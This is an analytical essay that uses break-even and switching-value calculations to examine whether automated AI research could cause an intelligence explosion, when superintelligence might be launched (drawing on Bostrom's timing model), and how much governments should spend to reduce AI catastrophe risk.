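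The estimate of the elasticity uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing power, then computing power and labour are good substitutes.

In the first specification, research combines labour with raw computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). In the second, research combines labour with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive as those models have grown. The estimated elasticity in this specification is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour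 adds nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations thus yield elasticity estimates on opposite sides of 1. Which estimate is relevant depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

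Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. As they acknowledge, this treats the number of large experiments as constant, even though it is one of the two inputs in the second specification. The first specification's estimate also falls below 1 in one of their checks, which calculates the price of computing power differently and gives 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in this model 0.89 and 2.58 lead to different conditions.

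Whitfill and Wu's elasticity measures how well labour of any kind can make up for scarce experiments, whereas the σ in Tadepalli's model measures how easily one research task can replace another, and so how well AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. A value of 0.61 is compatible with an explosion in Tadepalli's model, because AI systems keep taking over more of the tasks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the same value would rule out an explosion unless φ exceeded 1. A draw that passes both of Tadepalli's tests could therefore still fail to produce an explosion because experiments are scarce.

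### How close today's loop is

All these conditions describe AI systems that do all of the research, or a steadily growing share of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that applies to the present, when people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

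With full automation and fixed chips, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Today their product may be below 1, because better software raises only part of the research effort.

For the first term, they assume that software efficiency and research input both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Data on training runs suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so the third term is 6.5. The middle term has to make up the difference:

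1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff later reported, which works out to about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

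On the logarithmic scale that the condition uses, the gain per point is ln(4) / 16 = 0.087. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.56, or 56% of the threshold. Arithmetic on the same inputs shows what would close the gap:

| Input | Baseline | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over the 16 points | 4-fold | about 12-fold |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3-fold | about 7-fold |

The first switching value looks safe, since even the fourfold speed-up is probably too high. The second looks less safe. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold, and using the 10-fold estimate would raise the result from 0.56 to 1.18. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the result. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in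 six months.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If most of the speed-up came recently, that gain is higher than 9%. Suppose engineers went from a twofold to a fourfold speed-up during the last 4.5 points. The gain per point over that stretch would have been right at the threshold, with the average over all 16 points unchanged. Chan and colleagues report a sign of such a pattern. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

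In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because the three terms can change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI systems speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI research can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. The loop might look self-sustaining at first and then stall. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, so his baseline can meet them while the present loop is still below its threshold.

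### Large speed-ups below the threshold

Automating AI research could have a substantial effect even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automation would speed up progress even without a software intelligence explosion. Whatever r is, the research workforce may suddenly become much larger when AI systems take over. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

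The pace formula shows how long the effect would last with fixed hardware. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling every year and automation makes progress ten times faster (an invented figure) overnight. The table gives progress in each of the next two years, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| r | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.83 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
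| 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.01 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| 1.26 | No limit after about 5 months | |

With r at 0.7, progress fades quickly, but the company still gets almost four years of progress in the first year and five in the first two. The rows for 0.99 and 1.01 differ little over this period, although they are on opposite sides of the threshold. For someone worried about having too little time to prepare, a better conclusion rule might be "at least three years of progress in the first year". Its switching value for r is about 0.61, which is below every central estimate in the earlier table.

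If computing power keeps growing, the speed-up need not fade at all. Forethought's calculator assumes steady growth in both training and running capacity. In a simplified version, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times computing power, so

growth in efficiency = r × (growth in efficiency + growth in computing power)

Solving for growth in efficiency gives r / (1 − r) times the growth in computing power, or 2.33 times when r is 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 16-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold if research depended on human staff growing at Tadepalli's baseline rate. On the logarithmic scale, progress would be 4.6 times as fast as long as the chip supply kept growing at that rate. It would be at least twice as fast for any r above about 0.31.

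These calculations assume that more researchers produce more progress. But if Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right and the elasticity is close to zero, a company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers without more capacity for large experiments would make almost no extra progress. In that case, the tenfold jump would not happen, whatever the value of r.

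## Break-even risk in deciding whether and when to launch superintelligence

If AI research leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field, someone will have to decide whether to launch it. The switching value for that choice is the break-even risk of catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this risk for people alive today. His "person-affecting" approach counts the interests of existing people and leaves out anyone who might be born later. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and people would keep dying if superintelligence were never launched. In his model, a launch is a single event that either kills everyone at once or succeeds.

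### Launching now or never

If a person's risk of dying is the same every year, their life expectancy is one divided by the yearly death rate. Bostrom sets the death rate before launch, m0, at 1/40, which gives people 40 more years on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, better medicine lowers the rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This rate, m1, is about 1/1,400. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after launch, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone. Then

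value of never launching = q0 / m0

value of launching now = (1 − x) × q1 / m1

Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the break-even risk:

x = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the top row, doubling the quality of life barely changes the break-even risk, but it halves the chance of success a launch needs to break even, from 2.9% to 1.4%. In the bottom row, where people gain only 20 years, quality affects the break-even risk far more.

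The formula can also be solved for life expectancy. With no change in quality, launching breaks even when life expectancy after launch is 40 / (1 − x) years. That is 50 years if the risk is 20%, 80 years if it is 50%, and 400 years if it is 90%. Two people who put the risk at 50% therefore only need to agree on whether remaining life expectancy would at least double, not on whether 1,400 years is realistic.

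These figures are averages that assume everyone benefits. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that perhaps only the world's 3,000 billionaires would benefit. The average life would then be about four and a half hours longer, and the break-even risk would be roughly 0.001%.

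Other commenters object that a launch could have results worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If there were a 20% chance of 1,400-year lives that were as bad as present lives are good, the break-even risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 57%. It would fall by 40 percentage points because offsetting the 20% chance of such lives would require an additional 20% chance of success, and both would reduce the share left for extinction.

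### Launching now or later

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. A developer could also wait while researchers make the system safer, and the comparison is then between launching now and launching slightly later.

A simplified rule ignores the years people live before launch, since they are few compared with 1,400. The aim is then to maximise a person's chance of living to see a successful launch. If the launch happens after t years and the risk at that time is p, this chance is

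e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p)

Suppose safety research reduces the risk at a rate g. During a short wait, people die at the rate m0, and each death matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is m0 × (1 − p). The benefit is the fall in risk, g × p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

m0 × (1 − p) = g × p, so p = m0 / (m0 + g)

With m0 at 1/40 and g at 5% a year, the break-even risk is 0.025 / 0.075, or 33%. If the risk starts at 50%, it reaches 33% after ln(0.50 / 0.33) / 0.05, or about 8 years.

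Bostrom includes the years before launch, and his formula for the break-even risk is

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + g)

Bostrom defines a fall of 5% a year as 5% of the remaining risk, which makes g equal to −ln(0.95), or 0.051. The break-even risk is then 31.8% and the wait is 8.8 years. The simplified rule makes the wait slightly too short because it leaves out the value of the life people enjoy while they wait. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, the rule gives a wait of 9.1 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's table.

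His formula can be rewritten as

p = (1 − m1 / m0) × m0 / (m0 + g)

The first factor is the 97% break-even risk from the choice between launching now and never launching. The second is the simplified rule. If safety research achieves nothing, g is zero and the second factor is 1, so the break-even risk is again 97%. The drop from 97% to 32% therefore comes almost entirely from adding the option to wait.

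The break-even risk also varies between people because their remaining life expectancy, m0, differs. Under the simplified rule, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the person with 10 years left would want an immediate launch, and the person with 60 would want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many of the old and sick, favours an earlier launch.

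### Why fast and slow safety progress both shorten the wait

The next table uses Bostrom's formula with an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Break-even risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months |

When safety improves very slowly, a year of waiting leads to more deaths and reduces the risk only a little, so a high risk is worth accepting. When safety improves very quickly, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, which happens soon. The longest delay, about 9.6 years, occurs when the risk falls by just under 8% a year.

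The rate of safety progress also has a switching value. With an initial risk of 50%, waiting beats an immediate launch only if the risk falls by more than 2.3% a year. The required rate rises to about 9% a year for an initial risk of 20%, 37% for 5%, and 91% for 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is already very low must therefore expect extremely fast safety progress to favour even a short delay.

Bostrom presents these results as contour charts of the best delay, with initial risk plotted against the rate of safety progress. The best delay first lengthens and then shortens as progress gets faster, so a contour can bend back on itself. At an initial risk of 50%, for example, the nine-year contour is crossed when progress is about 5% a year and again at about 12%.

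In the model, never launching is optimal if the initial risk is above 97% and safety never improves. One published table wrongly gives a delay of 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delay as about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

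So far, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years at a rate ρ, purely because those years come later. The break-even risk then becomes

p = (1 − (q0 / q1) × (m1 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ)) × (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + g)

As before, the first factor is the break-even risk when the choice is to launch now or never, and the second adjusts it for the option to wait. The table shows how the first factor and the best delay change with people's preferences. The delays are from Bostrom's tables, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

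| Preferences | Break-even risk, now or never | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3%, life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good after launch | 94% | None | 4.1 years |
| 3%, life twice as good, diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

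A 3% discount rate more than halves the now-or-never figure, because most of the 1,400 years are so far in the future that they get little weight. It has less effect on the delay, which mainly depends on how fast the risk falls.

Discounting usually favours waiting, but it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. With an initial risk of 50% and life equally good before and after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is twice as good after launch, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years. Even then, discounting can favour waiting if safety improves slowly. With an initial risk of 80% that falls by only 1% a year, the delay grows from 21.9 to 31.4 years.

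The last row assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to

(discounted, quality-adjusted years)^(1 − γ)

where γ, the curvature, measures how quickly extra years lose value. His central figure is 0.26, which comes from health economists' studies of how people value length of life.

This curvature implies more tolerance for risk than many people may have. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. A person with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse the coin flip, but would accept up to a 40% risk of death for the same gain. At 0.35, Bostrom's highest figure, the limit is 36%. Someone who would risk no more than 10% to double their remaining life has a γ of about 0.85. Without discounting, the now-or-never figure for that person is 42% instead of 97%. With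 a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, it is 18% instead of 61%. The health studies can only have asked people about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about gambles to gain several centuries of life.

### When safety progress is uneven

Researchers may make faster progress once they can study a finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for the five years after that, and at 2% from then on.

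The break-even risk changes whenever the pace of progress changes. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, it is about 3% in the first stage, 12% in the second and 37% in the third. If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, it falls to 35% by the end of the first stage and 26% by the end of the second, staying well above break-even throughout both stages. When progress then slows to 5% a year, the break-even risk jumps to 37%, and the best choice immediately changes from waiting to launching. Bostrom's calculation, which adds diminishing value, also gives a pause of 1.3 years. Many of his other scenarios produce delays of exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because progress slows at those points.

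Under the model, it can also be best to build the system sooner and then pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and the risk falls by only 5% a year until the system is built. The best plan is then to build it immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years.

He then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The developer doesn't know that risk and revises an estimate of it after each result, so the best plan is to launch after enough passes and keep waiting after failures, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years after the system is ready. In another, it delays the launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

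This analysis assumes that somebody controls the launch date. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. A company acting alone can pause only until a competitor catches up, and he estimates that any company's current lead is a few months at most.

### Counting humanity instead of individuals

The simplified rule has the same form as an earlier result by Binder, from 2021. In Binder's model, the aim is for humanity to survive and reach a good future, so the cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. As Bostrom describes it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk. If safety means the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, it improves at a proportional rate of g × p / (1 − p). Setting that equal to the yearly background risk of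 extinction, λ, gives

p = λ / (λ + g)

This is the simplified rule with λ in place of m0. The two numbers differ greatly because individuals die far more often than species go extinct. The next table assumes that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The two extinction rates are invented.

| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly rate | Break-even risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today | 2.5% | 33% | 8 years |
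| Humanity's survival, in a dangerous world | 1% | 17% | 22 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a safer world | 0.1% | 2% | 65 years |

Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer could therefore disagree about the acceptable risk by a factor of 17 if one counts individual deaths and the other counts only extinction. Binder's condition also means that a government afraid of its own destruction might launch at a higher risk than would be best for humanity, because its yearly risk of being destroyed is higher than the yearly risk of human extinction.

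Bostrom took the wider view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile in theory, provided it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a successful launch leads to a civilisation that lasts until a fixed date L years from now, and every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of d years loses a fraction d / L of that value. If the delay cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero and adds no risk of its own, it breaks even when d is 1% of L.

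| Length of the future (L) | Break-even delay for removing a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

On this view, the deaths of people alive today hardly affect the answer, since even a century is a tiny part of a long future. Those deaths matter much more on the person-affecting view, because they are then the only loss from a future without people.

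### Economic growth against extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones examines a different benefit, faster economic growth, in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run it. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. The total risk worth accepting also becomes much larger if AI lowers death rates.

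A simplified version with invented inputs shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, consumption doesn't grow without it, and the risk of extinction is 1% for each year that it runs. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

growth rate / extinction risk > value of a year of life / yearly consumption

The left side is 10% / 1%, or 10. The right side is the value of a year of life in money, and this example assumes it starts at 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the right side rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

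How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which here applies to consumption instead of years of life. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same value. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | AI runs for | Consumption grows | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
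| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in each row, but the total risk worth accepting differs by a factor of 14.

Longer lives avoid this problem, because the value of an extra year at today's standard of living doesn't depend on how much people value luxuries. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and changed nothing else, a one-off launch would break even at a 50% risk for all three values of γ, as long as people valued later years as much as earlier ones. This helps explain why Bostrom's figures are so high, since most of the benefit in his model is extra life.

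### Objections to leaving out future people

The most common criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the moral assumption largely determines the answer. If only living people count, and superintelligence is their only route to very long lives, a large gamble will nearly always look attractive. One commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality.

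Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Readers would therefore have to decide how much weight it deserves before treating the result of the calculation as a recommendation.

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, argues that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He leaves the wish for the world to continue to a separate analysis of extinction risk. The first answer is reasonable, but if living people want humanity to continue, a calculation made on their behalf should count that wish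 among their interests.

Even a weak wish of this kind can lengthen the delay considerably. The commenter who found the error in the table also asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The delay can grow so much because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum. Waiting several years too long reduces it only a little, so a small weight on future people is enough to justify the wait.

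Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die. The now-or-never model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400-year lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild.

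Bostrom replies that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match. He adds that the second deal leaves people with very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians. Both points are reasons to judge the first deal, as well as the second, by more than average life expectancy.

### Running the model again later

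Suppose the model's recommended delay is three years. One commenter argues that if people run the model again next year, the population will still have about 40 years left to live on average, so the recommended delay will again be three years, and repeating this every year would postpone the launch forever.

In the basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is 8.8 years. A year later the risk is 47.5%, the break-even risk is still 31.8%, and the best delay is 7.8 years. A new population with the same death rate would choose the same launch date.

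The objection has some force against the version with diminishing value. In that version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk is 20.6%. But if the risk starts at 20%, the best time is after 1.1 years, when it is 17.9%. Someone who reran the model on the planned launch date would therefore wait at least another year. The answer changes because the model treats the years people have lived since its start date as a gain they can no longer lose, which makes them more willing to take risks. A new run resets those years to zero. The postponements would eventually stop, since at a risk of 5% the best choice is to launch immediately.

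In another footnote, Bostrom describes two ways people's preferences could make a delay endless. People who give far more weight to the immediate future may keep deciding "not today", like a swimmer who hesitates to enter cold water. Or the decision may always belong to people who are neither old nor ill and would prefer to wait a few more decades.

### Reading 97% as an acceptable risk

In a reply to a commenter, Bostrom explains that the 97% figure means only that launching would increase life expectancy at extinction risks up to that level, under the stated assumptions. He does not accept that this makes a 97% risk "acceptable". The figure leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

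The paper's wording makes the misreading easy, though. Its abstract concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a reader could reasonably connect that phrase with the paper's most striking number, which comes from its simplest model.

The 97% figure is also a poor guide within the person-affecting view, because it leaves out the option to wait. If the risk starts at 90% and falls by 5% a year, launching immediately gives people an average of 140 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Waiting about 20 years, until the risk reaches 32%, raises the average to about 590.

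## Break-even for spending and programmes to reduce AI risk

A government or charity deciding whether to pay for AI safety work needs to know the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost. Regulators have long calculated thresholds like this, usually because they could put a monetary value on a rule's costs but not on its benefits. The decision to launch superintelligence has a different threshold, which is the level of risk at which launching breaks even.

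### Break-even analysis in regulation

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations. The circular recommends break-even analysis when unpriced benefits or costs are likely to be important. HM Treasury gives similar advice for unpriced benefits.

The edition of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023, but the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to revoke the new edition and bring back the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, although OMB's online list of circulars still showed the 2023 edition in May 2026. The change matters for programmes whose benefits come late, because agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year under the 2003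 edition, compared with 2% under the 2023 edition. A benefit ten years away loses 18% of its value at 2% and almost half at 7%.

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example from Cass Sunstein, who once ran OMB's regulatory review office. A project has benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million, but it would kill a thousand sea otters. Dividing the $5 million surplus by 1,000 gives a break-even value of $5,000 an otter. Anyone who values an otter at more than that should oppose the project.

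With security rules, the missing figure is more often a probability. An agency may have a fair idea of the damage an attack would do, but not of how many attacks a rule would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screening rule costs $500 million a year and that an attack would cause $20 billion of damage. Then

break-even reduction in the yearly chance of an attack = $500 million / $20 billion = 2.5 percentage points

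The rule therefore has to prevent one attack every 40 years. If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, preventing one every 200 years is enough.

The obvious objection is that such a figure can't settle whether the rule is worthwhile. If nobody knows how many attacks the rule would prevent, nobody can say whether preventing one every 40 years is realistic, and an official who already likes the rule can declare that it is.

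Sunstein (2013) gives part of the reply in *Nonquantifiable*, arguing that the method is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing figure. One bound may be enough to settle the decision. If security experts agree that the yearly chance of an attack is below 1%, no rule can lower it by 2.5 percentage points, so the screening rule cannot break even, however effective it is. If they agree only that the chance is between 1% and 20%, the objection stands, because the agency knows what it needs to find out but still can't tell whether to adopt the rule.

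In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis when quantification is impossible. In an article on financial regulation, he concedes that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis because important variables are missing, but he still considers it a way to test whether a measure would improve social welfare.

### A threshold of three in a million

Programmes to reduce AI risk suit this method because their budgets are much easier to estimate than their effects. Suppose a $10 billion programme would protect 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. To price the benefit, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $1,000 on average to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent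 one expected death. With that value,

break-even reduction in risk = $10 billion / (330 million × $10 million) = 3 in a million

The programme costs about $30 a person, and $30 is what a person would pay to avoid a 3-in-a-million risk of death.

Whether a reduction of that size is plausible depends on the total risk. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the programme needs to remove only 0.03% of that risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the programme has to remove 30% of it, and if the chance is 1 in a million, no programme can break even at this price.

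It is also hard to tell whether the programme meets this low threshold. No experiment could measure a 3-in-a-million change in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the programme might even do harm, for instance if its research made AI systems more capable sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 2 in a million, so the programme falls below the break-even threshold, although it is more likely to help than harm.

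### Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe budget

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a much larger set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade if the risk is spread evenly.

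Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the measures together lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefit at the end, so they discount the benefit at 7% for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

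The next table derives switching values from these figures.

| Input | Baseline | Switching value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.062 points | −38% |
| Cost | $400 billion | $646 billion | +61% |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $4.3 million | −38% |
| Discount rate | 7% | 12.3% | +75% |

These margins are understated because Shulman and Thornley chose every baseline to be unfavourable to spending. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Leaving out Americans not yet born makes less difference, since about 80% of the life-years saved belong to people alive today. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still covers the cost.

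The margin nearly disappears if we value extra years of healthy life, as health economists often do, instead of whole lives. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at about $412 billion, only 3% more than the measures cost. At the older US benchmark of $50,000, the full set would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points, but would pass comfortably if it reduced risk by 0.5.

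The reduction in risk is the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the estimate more vividly without adding evidence for it. Comparing the switching value with the total risk is a better test. The switching value of 0.062 percentage points is about a thirtieth of the decade's 1.85% risk, which seems a modest reduction for $400 billion. But if the decade's risk were only 0.1%, the measures would have to remove more than 60% of it to break even.

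They can base their estimate for pandemics on past ones. Covid-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a yearly chance of about 1%. Lowering that chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. The observed frequency provides the kind of bound that Sunstein recommends, but there is no such frequency for AI catastrophes.

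Even if the whole budget breaks even, that also doesn't show that each item in it is worth buying. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, while most of the rest goes to defences against disease. If those defences produced the whole 0.1-point reduction, the budget would still break even although the AI work had no benefit. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work alone breaks even if it lowers the risk by 15 in a million. That is five times the earlier threshold because lives count for less, the benefit arrives ten years later, and the catastrophe kills only five ninths of people. Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a century implies about 1% a decade, so the work would need to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk.

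They also give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which they find too expensive for the US alone but worthwhile for several countries sharing the cost. The measure becomes worthwhile for the US alone if a life is valued at more than $10.8 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure is already higher, so by that standard the US should pay the full $1 trillion if no one else contributes, even with 7% discounting.

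### Jones on the best level of spending

A programme that breaks even may still be much smaller or larger than it should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount. In his model, people spend a fixed share of GDP on safety each year for about a decade, after which AI either causes extinction or doesn't. With x as the share of GDP,

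risk of extinction = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using a more intuitive input, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and because he discounts the future by 1% a year, this falls to about 120 years. The baseline risk is 1% and half of it is removable, so people would be willing to give up 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP, to remove that half. Jones shows that the best spending is zero when, approximately,

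ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

where T is the number of years until the risk arrives. At baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Without his approximation for α it is 4.2.

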